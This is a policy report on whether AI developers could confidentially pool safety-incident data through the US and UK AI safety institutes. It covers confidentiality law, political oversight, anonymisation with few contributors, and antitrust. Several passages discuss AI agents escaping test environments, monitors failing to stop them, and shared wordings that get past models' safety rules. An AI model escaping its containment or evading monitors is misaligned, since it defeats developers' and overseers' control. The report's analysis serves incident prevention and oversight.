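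The Trade Secrets Act is only a partial barrier, because it permits any disclosure authorised by law, and another agency may have a statute entitling it to the information. The CRADA statute bans disclosure without mentioning other agencies, so one could argue that showing them a file is not disclosure. CAISI's existing agreements encourage wide access, and evaluators from across government may join its tests. This suits national security research, but a company would want far fewer people to see its incident reports.

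A contract can set tighter limits, as one did in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (Allegra, 2011), a judgment of the Court of Federal Claims. In October 2000 Spectrum, a small manufacturer, signed a CRADA with the Air Force to improve a conveyor system for assembling bombs. The contract let the Air Force show Spectrum's secrets only to employees and contractors who needed them for the joint work and were bound by a written confidentiality agreement.

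The Air Force then decided to buy a new conveyor through open competition, and put people from the joint project on the buying team. A superior told the engineer writing the specifications not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he did so repeatedly. The Air Force sent a draft containing Spectrum's ideas to the company's competitors, and one of them won the contract.

The court held that the Air Force had broken the agreement by passing the information to its own officials as well as to outsiders. So a promise to keep reports from colleagues can be enforceable. But Spectrum sued in 2004 and the court did not settle the damages until 2011, long after the secrets had been disclosed. The case also shows the risk for an institute in letting the same people read incident reports and evaluate rival models, with only an instruction to keep the two jobs apart.

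### Courts and legislators

A CRADA offers some protection in private lawsuits. In the Court of Federal Claims' *Hitkansut LLC v. United States* (2013), a company that accused Oak Ridge National Laboratory of infringing its patent asked for records of the laboratory's work with private partners. According to a summary by the legal database midpage (2013), the court held that the statute kept the partners' confidential information out of discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence. The court gave the laboratory's own data no such privilege.

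The ruling dealt with a civil case, so it does not establish that CAISSI could refuse a prosecutor. An institute also cannot protect the copy that stays with the developer. The Court of Federal Claims' *HITKANSUT LLC et al v. USA* records that the patent owner later asked the court to make Eaton Corporation, one of the laboratory's partners, hand over documents itself. Someone suing an AI company over an incident could likewise demand the company's original logs. The realistic aim is that reporting to the institute should not make a company easier to sue than keeping quiet would.

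In Britain, a judge can order the disclosure of confidential documents if a fair trial requires it. Ministers may object that release would damage the public interest, but the judge decides. The judge would give some weight to a promise of confidentiality from AISI, but could still order disclosure.

The institutes would find it harder to refuse legislators. FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. In Britain, select committees can ask for papers but usually rely on ministers to cooperate. The House of Commons can vote to demand documents from the government. A committee might agree to read a report in private, but neither institute could guarantee that it would.

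### Police and intelligence agencies in Britain

AISI has no general legal duty to keep a developer's report from the police. English law does not usually protect a confidence that conceals serious wrongdoing, so AISI could hand over evidence of a crime even if it had promised secrecy. AISI has a joint team with the Home Office, so this could realistically happen.

Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give the intelligence services information that helps them do their work, and doing so breaches no duty of confidence. A contract between AISI and a developer could therefore not reliably keep a report from GCHQ. AISI already works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

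Many developers might accept this, because they already want the security services' help against foreign spies and GCHQ does not prosecute companies. They would worry more about a competition authority or a future AI regulator. No published agreement stops AISI from passing reports to either.

Britain gives firmer protection to witness statements held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is also part of a ministry, the Department for Transport. By law, the branch must keep them confidential unless the High Court finds that the case for disclosure is stronger. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The court gave them film from the cockpit but not the pilot's statements. Parliament could write a similar rule for AI incident reports without moving AISI out of government.

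### The controls on Mythos and Fable

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has already restricted a developer's models. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called the result, in effect, a licensing regime that might later reach other developers. The controls lasted 18 days and followed concern in the executive branch about what the models could do, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

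There is no evidence that Commerce used CAISSI's test data against Anthropic. Axios reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, so at least some of the alarm came from a source other than CAISSI's tests. Chris Fall, then CAISSI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but Transformer reports that senior officials and business leaders fought over the decision with little regard for CAISSI's tests.

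CAISI's work may even have helped Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, quotes the company as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

The episode would still make a cautious company wary of giving CAISSI confidential reports. Lutnick sets CAISSI's tasks and also signed the controls, and no published rule would have stopped him from asking CAISSI for everything it knew about Mythos. If CAISSI had held a confidential report that Mythos had once escaped from a test environment, it would have supported the controls better than most test results, and the company would have had to trust that nobody would ask for it.

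AISI's parent department has not had such powers over models, but the reorganisation of ministries could change that. The old Department for Business and Trade ran Britain's export licensing. If AISI and licensing both move into the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, AISI will be in much the same position as CAISSI.

### Who directs CAISSI?

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISSI. He was out four days later. Transformer says the White House stepped in to remove him, and that people attributed this partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. In Mitchell's milder account, the Commerce Department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

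Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director, but gave no reason for the resignation. In an August letter released by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Congressman Ro Khanna cited public reports that the White House had pushed out both men, and asked Lutnick to justify their removal.

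In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to bring three senior CAISSI officials into the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. A Commerce official said the move was not a hostile takeover, because Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

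The same month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across government. A developer might now wonder whether the White House and the head of the intelligence agencies would see what it reported to CAISSI.

In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, which still had no permanent director.

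Critics quoted in the story feared that officials might politicise the centre's work or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. In the first case, officials might use a company's near misses against it because it was on bad terms with the administration. In the second, a company the administration favoured might persuade someone to hold back a finding that its rivals needed. Either would ruin a pool, and an informal reporting line makes both harder to detect because nobody has written down who may see the data or change the findings.

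### AISI under a minister

AISI is no more independent in law. Its staff are civil servants in a ministry, and their job is to serve the minister, who could ask to see a developer's report. They could object that the company had supplied it in confidence, but no statute gives AISI's director the final say. In July 2026 Transformer reported that Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so information in AISI's files could reach Downing Street through her.

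Britain's arrangement has the advantage of being more open. The government has announced the main changes to AISI's name, remit and leadership, so developers know fairly well whom they are dealing with, but they have no guarantee that the next government will keep AISI as it is.

### Why closeness might be worth it

The Associated Press reports that some people think CAISSI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The dispute over the export controls also shows what can happen when technical experts are too far from power. AISI, which has closer ties with the rest of government, seems to have more influence.

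A government body can also draw on intelligence that a private one cannot. If three developers reported odd attempts to get at their models' weights, an analyst with access to intelligence might recognise the methods of a foreign spy agency, and the government could then warn the other companies or act against the attackers. AI analysts might need that kind of help often, whereas MITRE's aviation analysts seldom do.

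These are good reasons for an institute to be able to talk to the security agencies, but weaker reasons for letting those agencies, or politicians, read every report with the company's name on it. Analysts with security clearance could compare reports with intelligence inside the institute and pass on their findings without naming the companies. In an emergency, officials would need to know which company was involved. The institute could say in advance when it would tell them, much as NASA warns pilots that it passes on evidence of crimes and accidents. Companies would then know the exceptions when deciding what to report.

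In the table, "contract" means that the institute would have to promise the protection in writing. No published agreement with a developer contains such a promise for incident reports.

| Protection | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a developer's report from public requests | Exists, if the report counts as commercial and private | Exists, if the report is confidential; the public interest can still override it |
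| Keeping the institute's own test results from public requests | Weak; up to five years under a CRADA | Exists, but usually with a public-interest test |
| Criminal penalties for staff who leak commercial secrets | Exists | No general offence |
| Keeping reports out of private lawsuits | Contract (a CRADA) | Absent; a judge decides |
| Keeping reports from regulators and competition authorities | Contract, with uncertain force | Contract, with uncertain force |
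| Keeping reports from prosecutors and intelligence agencies | No clear protection | Absent for intelligence; weak for crime |
| Keeping reports from legislators | Absent | Absent |
| Legal independence from ministers or the White House | Absent | Absent |

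## Can data from so few developers be made anonymous?

An institute could keep every report confidential and still expose the company that sent it, because its findings go back to people who know the industry well. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, and an agreement with Meta would make six. If MITRE circulates a finding about one unnamed airline out of 46, staff at a rival airline have 45 candidates. An engineer at one of six AI developers would have only five, and any detail in the finding may shorten the list.

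### What k-anonymity promises

A set of records is k-anonymous if each record looks the same as at least k−1 others in every detail a reader could match with outside information. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) shows why removing names is not enough. A Massachusetts agency had released the health records of about 135,000 state employees, which it believed were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked up the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postal district, so she could use those details to pick out his medical records.

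The remedy is to blur or remove details until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Five is a common choice for k (Cohen 2022, *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*). With six developers, that would mean publishing only records that could have come from nearly any of them.

The intermediary would also have to count companies rather than records. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, so a pool would have plenty of records. But Sweeney's definition assumes that each record belongs to a different person. If one developer files 14 nearly identical reports, each closely matches 13 others, but all 14 point to the same company.

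Even when the count is correct, a finding can reveal information about individual developers. Suppose it shows that a certain type of monitor failed at all three developers that use it. Readers can't tell which record belongs to which company, but they can tell that each of the three had a failure. *A-COMPASS* (2026) calls this a homogeneity attack, and describes another in which the reader uses background knowledge to rule out possibilities. AI researchers know a lot about their rivals, partly because they change employers.

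The blurring itself can reveal information. Cohen proved that if a data holder blurs no more than it must, readers can sometimes undo part of the blurring. If two otherwise identical records both have the "tool" entry hidden, the tools must have been different, or there would have been no need to hide them. Cohen also used LinkedIn to identify three students in an online learning platform's dataset, which experts had anonymised with k set at five. A company trying to find out which rival had lost control of a model would have more information to work with than LinkedIn provides.

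### Six developers and one safeguard

All the companies and figures in this example are invented. Six developers tell an intermediary how often, in one quarter, a monitor failed to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment.

| Developer (invented) | Coding agents | Browser agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 |
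| F | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All six | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Suppose the intermediary sends round one of D's reports without the name: "In mid-May, an agent built on a model with over two trillion parameters left its test environment while using a shopping feature." Rivals can narrow down the source in three steps:

1. The date. Only A, C, D and E released new models in June, so they are the likeliest to have been testing one in mid-May. That leaves four.
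2. The model size. Of those four, only C and D train models that large.
3. The product feature. Only D has announced a shopping feature.

The intermediary could leave out the shopping feature, so that A, B, E and F would have to guess between C and D. But C knows that the report isn't its own, so it can still identify D.

Totals are safer, though they still reveal some information. If the intermediary publishes only the total of 40, B can subtract its own 9 and work out that the other five had 31 between them, an average of 6.2 each. B learns that its monitor failed more often than its rivals' did on average, which is useful, but it can't tell how many failures any one rival had.

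If the intermediary breaks the total down, companies may be able to work out each other's figures. Only A and C reported failures with coding agents, 12 in all. If they know they are the only two companies testing such agents, A can subtract its own 8 to learn that C had 4, and C can work out A's count the same way. *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for official statisticians, gives the equivalent example of two mining companies in one region. Withholding the 12 does not help if the intermediary still publishes the 40 and the 28, because anyone can subtract one from the other.

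With three contributors, none can calculate another's figure exactly by subtracting its own from the total, but one may still be able to estimate it closely. Suppose three developers had 20, 4 and 1 failures, for a total of 25. The second can subtract its own 4 and learn that the largest had at most 21, which is 5% too high. Statistical agencies have rules against publishing totals that one contributor dominates. Two contributors could also combine their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's. An adviser who works for both could do the same, as could an outside firm that tests models for several developers.

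Finally, suppose F sends its figures late. The intermediary first publishes a total of 38 for five developers and then 40 for six. Each total looks safe by itself, but anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that F had 2. Ritchie, in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, explains that an agency can't fully prevent this, because it would need to know every table that anyone would ever produce from the same data.

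### What the remedies cost

Delaying a bulletin makes its date less revealing and gives other developers time to have similar failures. The bulletin can keep its technical detail, but it may arrive too late. Anthropic and Meta disclosed the same type of configuration error about a week apart, so a bulletin delayed by three months would probably have helped neither.

Replacing details with broad categories would make D much harder to identify, but it would also remove much of what engineers need. The intermediary could change "mid-May" to "the second quarter", "over two trillion parameters" to "a large model" and "a shopping feature" to "a tool". The bulletin would then report that a large model had left its test environment while using a tool, which every developer already knows can happen.

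A minimum number of contributors is easy to explain and enforce. The usual minimum is three, the lowest number at which one contributor can't calculate another's figure exactly. Ritchie found no equivalent statistical case for any higher number, and concluded that people use ten because others do. A minimum of ten would stop a six-member pool from publishing anything. Even a minimum of three would delay a warning about a new kind of failure until three companies had suffered it, though the warning would be most valuable after the first.

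Random noise can protect contributors to large pools without distorting the results much, but it works badly for small ones. The best-known method is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can affect the published result. Suppose the intermediary caps each developer's count at 15 and chooses a fairly ordinary level of protection (written ε = 1). The standard technique then adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 15. If the true total is 40, the published total would be below 25 or above 55 more than a third of the time. If 46 companies had failures at the same average rate, their total would be about 307, and the same noise would change it by only about 5% on average. Gary Howarth, who helped write NIST's guidelines on the method, makes the general point that small groups stand out more and may need more noise. Adding random noise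 also isn't useful for a written explanation of how an agent got out.

The most promising remedy is to publish the lesson from an incident without describing the incident itself. Based on D's report, the intermediary might write, "Make sure that no tool gives an agent a network connection that the test environment is meant to block." An engineer can act on that without knowing the date, the model or the product. But she does not learn how often the problem occurred or which other fixes failed first, so she may find it harder to persuade her managers to spend a week on it.

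The intermediary could strengthen the lesson by privately asking the other five developers to check for the same weakness. If three found it, the bulletin could describe a fault in four companies' systems, which would be more convincing and harder to trace. However, all five would learn from the question that another developer had had the problem.

Contracts can help where these techniques fall short, as Sweeney notes. Members could promise not to try to identify each other, though they might still recognise a rival's product without trying. Developers may not always mind being identified. Airlines describe their own problems to competitors at ASIAS's closed meetings, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed serious incidents under their own names. Developers might therefore accept a detailed bulletin for members, even though a rival could probably guess the source, and a vaguer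 one for the public.

A leak would put developers in that arrangement at legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A plaintiff or prosecutor who traced a bulletin to its source would know which company's logs to demand.

### Do developers count the same things?

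Airlines' flight recorders all measure the same quantities, but AI developers run different tests, set different thresholds for failure and use different definitions of an incident. In the invented example, suppose A's 14 failures came from 7,000 test runs and F's 2 came from 200. A has the most failures, but F's monitor fails in 1% of runs, five times A's rate of 0.2%. If F also gives its agents harder tests, even the rates are misleading.

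There is also no settled way to count incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. An agent that tried to escape in the same way 300 times could add either 1 or 300 to a developer's total. They also found disagreement about whether to count events that harmed nobody. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm" events.

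The same event can therefore be reportable in one place and not in another. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use, and wants governments to make sure the lessons reach the whole industry.

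The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has the nearest thing to an international reporting form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and cut them to 29. The seven compulsory items are a title, a description, supporting material, details about the person reporting, the AI system's part in the event, its severity and the type of harm. The form also accepts "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it can include near misses.

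The OECD designed the form for governments and the public to use in many industries, so it would need changes for a confidential pool of frontier developers. Its optional items include the date, the system's name and version, and the organisation that built it. An intermediary would want all of these in the reports it receives but would have to remove or blur them before sharing anything. The form has no specific item for how many tests the developer ran or what counted as a failure, and without that information an analyst can't compare one company's figures with another's.

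NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance that defines control incidents and near misses, fits frontier developers better. However, it counts only "significant" actions as control incidents, and two careful companies could disagree about what is significant. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

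Even with an official definition, an intermediary would have to write its own rules for counting near misses. It would probably need a few years of reports to tell whether the rules worked, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

### Which data would pool well?

Results from a common test would be best suited to pooling. If an institute gives every developer's model the same tasks under the same conditions, as AISI did for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the results are comparable from the start. With six members, a private benchmark like those of ASIAS would reveal little if it compared each member with the average of the other five, though a published best or worst score might be easy to attribute. However, a common test finds only the problems its designers thought of.

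Signs of attack would also suit anonymous pooling, because the useful facts are about the attacker. Suppose someone is using thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Other developers need to know how to recognise the accounts, but not which company spotted them. The victim also has less to be embarrassed about than a company whose own model escaped.

MITRE runs a similar scheme for tax fraud. It collects data from the US tax authority, state revenue departments and tax-filing companies, and returns anonymised results. MITRE says that the fraud analysts taking part share findings daily and have prevented millions of dollars in false refunds. The comparison isn't perfect, since a report of an attack on a feature that only one AI developer offers would identify that developer.

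Pooled near misses would be moderately useful for drawing lessons but poor as statistics, because counts depend too much on how hard each company looks and what it chooses to record. An intermediary could instead look for conditions that tend to come before an escape, such as an agent repeatedly failing at the same task. The small number of companies matters less for such findings, because they are about how agents behave and each developer runs a great many agents.

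There is a precedent for a pool with very few members. In 2015 MITRE pooled data from three children's hospitals to look for factors linked to medication errors and to patients getting worse. Its researchers say they could predict which patients would deteriorate. Three hospitals were enough because the researchers were studying patients rather than comparing hospitals. AI developers would have to record comparable details about each test run before anyone could do the same for agents.

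Detailed accounts of failed safeguards would be the hardest data to pool. To learn from one, an engineer needs to know how the safeguard was built, what got past it and which repairs didn't work. Those facts may identify the company to anyone who knows its products, and could help an attacker if they leaked. Some failures can be shared without describing the safeguard. If a particular wording gets past one model's safety rules, the intermediary can pass it on for the other developers to try on their own models. An account of a fault in one company's unusual monitoring system might be of little use to the others anyway.

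### When speed matters more

Some warnings should go out at once, even if everyone can guess who sent them. Suppose a developer finds that agents can break out of isolation software that all six companies use. If the intermediary delays the warning to disguise its source, one of the other five may lose control of an agent in the meantime.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those deadlines apply to reports to the authorities, and a pool would need a similar deadline for the warnings it sends out. Developers could agree in advance which kinds of fault would trigger an immediate alert and what it would contain, so that nobody had to negotiate over anonymity during an emergency.

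## Would sending data through an institute remove the antitrust risk?

Sending safety data through CAISI or AISI would lower the antitrust risk but not remove it. A developer that tells an institute about its own failed safeguard isn't making a deal with a rival. The risk arises when the institute sends findings back to several competitors, who might use them to guess each other's plans or to slow down together. No American law specifically exempts AI safety data from antitrust law, and since 2023 the federal antitrust agencies have withdrawn much of the guidance that told companies how to share information safely.

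### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone can't break it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever their purpose, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

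Better safety does not count as such a benefit by itself. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to an argument against competition itself. AI developers therefore couldn't justify a joint delay simply by proving that it made the world safer. They could more easily defend a data pool by showing that it gave customers more reliable models and saved each company from repeating the others' mistakes.

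Information exchange is the antitrust term for competitors sharing business information, directly or through a third party. Courts usually judge it by the rule of reason. In another 1978 case, about makers of plasterboard, the Supreme Court said that exchanging data can sometimes make a market more competitive, depending largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. There are few frontier developers, which raises the antitrust risk because a small group can collude more easily. Sharing an account of a failed safeguard is less risky, however, because it reveals little about prices.

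The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the government's recent thinking. It explains the proposed settlement of a case against Agri Stats, a data company that serves the meat industry. The department worries about "market observability", meaning how well companies can see their rivals' strategic choices. It names several features that make shared information riskier:

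- Sensitivity. Prices, output and costs are the most sensitive. For AI developers, release dates and the abilities of unreleased models would be comparable.
- Detail. Figures for one company or product are generally riskier than averages, though averages and anonymised data can cause trouble too.
- Age. Recent data show what a rival is doing now.
- Reliability. Competitors can act on data more confidently if a trusted third party has audited them.

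An incident report about an unreleased model could be sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, so de-identifying it would protect developers from antitrust claims as well as embarrassment. If a bulletin leaves out the model's abilities and the date of the test, rivals can't use it to predict a launch.

The department is also concerned that a company has less reason to invest in finding a good idea if competitors can copy it immediately. Sharing safeguards could have the same effect. A developer whose agents rarely escape can advertise that to banks and hospitals, and it would gain less from the work if CAISSI gave everyone else the method. A court would have to weigh this against the benefit of spreading the method quickly. CAISSI could reduce the problem by describing what failed and leaving each company to design its own repair.

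### Telling the government and hearing from rivals

Suppose OpenAI tells CAISI that an agent escaped its test environment through a badly configured tool. This raises little antitrust concern because OpenAI is giving a government agency information about itself, without any agreement with a rival. The same is true of the existing testing agreements, each of which is between one developer and the government.

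In a pool, however, each developer would contribute partly to receive the others' findings. If they all signed the same terms, as airlines do in ASIAS, a court could well treat membership as an agreement among competitors to exchange information. It might do so even without a common document. The government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that some meat processors took part only on condition that their competitors did. A developer that told CAISSI it would report near misses if Google did the same would create similar evidence.

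But an agreement to exchange information is not illegal in itself. The court would then ask how the exchange affected competition, which would depend on what the institute sent back to the developers.

If CAISSI advised every developer to make sure that no tool gives an agent a forbidden network connection, each could act on the advice straight away without learning when a rival's next model will ship. But if a bulletin said that two developers had found a serious fault in their next models and were adding a month of tests, the other four would learn that they could also take an extra month without falling behind those two. That might be good for safety, but such knowledge also weakens competition. If the bulletin also recommended that everyone hold back new agents until they had fixed the fault, and the companies agreed, they might have made an illegal agreement to limit output.

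*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) analyses an arrangement similar to this last one. Developers would each sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one company's model failed, the others would also pause some of their work. Felstead thinks a court might see this as a coordinated limit on output, even though the developers had signed nothing with each other. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. If a law or regulation required the pause, the companies would not break antitrust law by obeying it.

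An institute that wanted to keep its pool legally safe would therefore leave advice about the pace of development out of its bulletins. Officials with legal power to delay a model could use the same findings to do so. CAISSI has no such power. If it asked developers to wait, and they discussed the request with each other before agreeing, its involvement might not protect them. Just Security warns that developers could face antitrust risk even by agreeing among themselves to give the government more than 30 days with each new model.

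Developers may also reach the same decision separately. If three of them read the same bulletin and each postpones a launch, they have not necessarily agreed to do so, and courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of a conspiracy. But plaintiffs look for further evidence that makes an agreement plausible, and regular contact through a data pool could help them. Each company would therefore want a record of its own reasons for waiting.

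### Why a federal agency's presence does not immunise companies

During the 1930s, major American oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known of the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials could not grant immunity by knowing about a scheme or tacitly approving it. Congress had set a procedure for getting approval, and the companies had not used it.

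CAISI would be in a weaker position than those officials because Congress has given it no procedure for approving cooperation between developers. Its tasks come from the commerce secretary's press release, which can't suspend the Sherman Act. Other legal routes include government-approved voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act and the argument that a system of regulation implicitly displaces antitrust law, but running a pool would not by itself make either available.

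CAISI itself would probably be immune from antitrust suits, but the developers could still be sued. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the US Postal Service under the antitrust laws because it was part of the federal government, and the same reasoning should protect CAISI.

The Justice Department might be reluctant to sue companies for joining another department's safety programme, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and they may not be as reluctant. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

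CAISI's involvement would still help. Its staff could remove commercial details before any competitor saw them, leaving a plaintiff without much of the evidence needed to prove harm. The staff also have no financial stake in developers charging more or releasing less. A written record of the agency's request and its reasons would support the companies' account of why they shared the data.

### A safety zone made for hospitals

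From 1996 to 2023, companies had a fairly clear recipe for sharing data through an intermediary. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued joint statements on antitrust enforcement in health care. One of them covered surveys of hospital prices and of wages and other costs. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies said, they would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

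- a third party, which could be a government agency, managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic;
- readers could not work out any one provider's figures.

The zone was written for health care, but lawyers in other industries also relied on it. A frontier AI pool would have met the first condition, since CAISSI is a government agency, but would have had difficulty meeting the others. A three-month delay would make most warnings useless. CAISSI has agreements with exactly five developers, so a statistic would have fallen outside the zone if even one of them had nothing to report.

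The 25% limit is harder to meet than it looks. In the previous section's invented example, developer A had 14 of the 40 escapes, or 35%, so even the total for all six companies would have broken the limit. Adding a seventh contributor with a few escapes would not have fixed this.

The agencies would look at the facts of an exchange that fell outside the safety zone, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. The zone also dealt with prices and costs, and sharing those carries much more antitrust risk than sharing accounts of failed safeguards. Another part of the 1996 statements was more lenient toward doctors who jointly gave purchasers data on medical outcomes, which is closer to safety data.

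The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Companies can still use the conditions as a checklist for cautious design, but the agencies no longer promise anything to companies that meet them.

### The case against Agri Stats

Two months after the FTC's withdrawal, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, an intermediary that had been collecting data on prices, costs and production from competing meat companies. Agri Stats audited the data and sent the companies detailed comparisons. According to Economic Liberties, a campaign group, the companies taking part sold more than 90% of America's broiler chickens and turkeys and 80% of its pork.

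The data in the weekly reports was six to 13 days old. The reports showed each company how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average and where it ranked among its competitors. Some categories had only two contributors. Agri Stats usually listed the companies in each report, and the reports were only "loosely anonymized", according to the complaint. Its consultants also pointed out products whose prices a client might raise. The company refused to sell the reports to supermarkets and restaurants.

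The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price when Agri Stats showed it was low as they were to cut a price when Agri Stats showed it was high. He also found that, after allowing for other causes, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when Agri Stats stopped reporting on pork.

An AI safety pool would lack the most damaging features of Agri Stats because it would not publish prices or advise anyone to raise them. But Agri Stats also audited its data, converted them to common measures and gave reports only to companies that submitted complete data of their own. The operators of a safety pool would want to do all three, and the incident hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed would also require companies to share information in order to receive it. The Justice Department objected to such practices at Agri Stats because they stopped competitors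 from hiding or manipulating data. A safety pool would adopt them for that same purpose, so its legal defence would have to depend on the content of its findings.

The case never went to trial. In April 2026 the court refused Agri Stats' request to rule for the company without one, and on 7 May the two sides proposed a settlement. The court ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime. In June the government invited 60 days of public comment, after which a judge would have to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest.

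If the judge approves the settlement, Agri Stats must stop issuing its sales reports, and a monitor will watch its other work for up to seven years. The company may still share most kinds of production and cost data, but mainly as industry averages. These limits are the closest thing to a current official model for acceptable data sharing, though the department negotiated them for one company with a long history of alleged abuse.

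| Feature | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats' remaining reports | A pool of six AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | Over three months | 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions | Urgent warnings could not wait |
| Contributors to a statistic | At least five | At least three for main statistics | Six at most, often fewer |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70% | 35% in the invented example |
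| Identity of contributors | Readers cannot work out one provider's figures | No list, number or ranking of participants | Everyone would know the likely members |
| Access for outsiders | No requirement | Anyone may buy most reports | Depends on a public version |

Public access could help an AI pool more than the other limits would. The Justice Department objected that meat companies had information their customers lacked, which gave the companies an advantage in negotiations. If CAISSI published a general version of each bulletin, customers would know roughly what the developers knew. The publication halt that officials reportedly imposed on CAISSI in June 2026 would therefore weaken the pool's antitrust position too.

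Private plaintiffs have also sued Agri Stats. On 1 September 2026 a judge approved its settlement with consumers who had accused it of helping to fix chicken prices. The company paid no cash but agreed to change its behaviour (Vickers, 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*). CAISSI is probably immune from such a suit, but a private body that ran the pool would have to plan for one.

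### Lost guidance and a new lawsuit

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

The old guidelines' safe harbours generally covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research where at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A pool that included every leading frontier developer would have qualified for neither. But the guidelines explained how officials would analyse a collaboration, and a company lawyer could at least cite them when approving one.

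The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that urged them to cover AI safety in it. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its analysis, after a bill on the subject was introduced in July 2026.

The risk became more concrete in September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less.

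According to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

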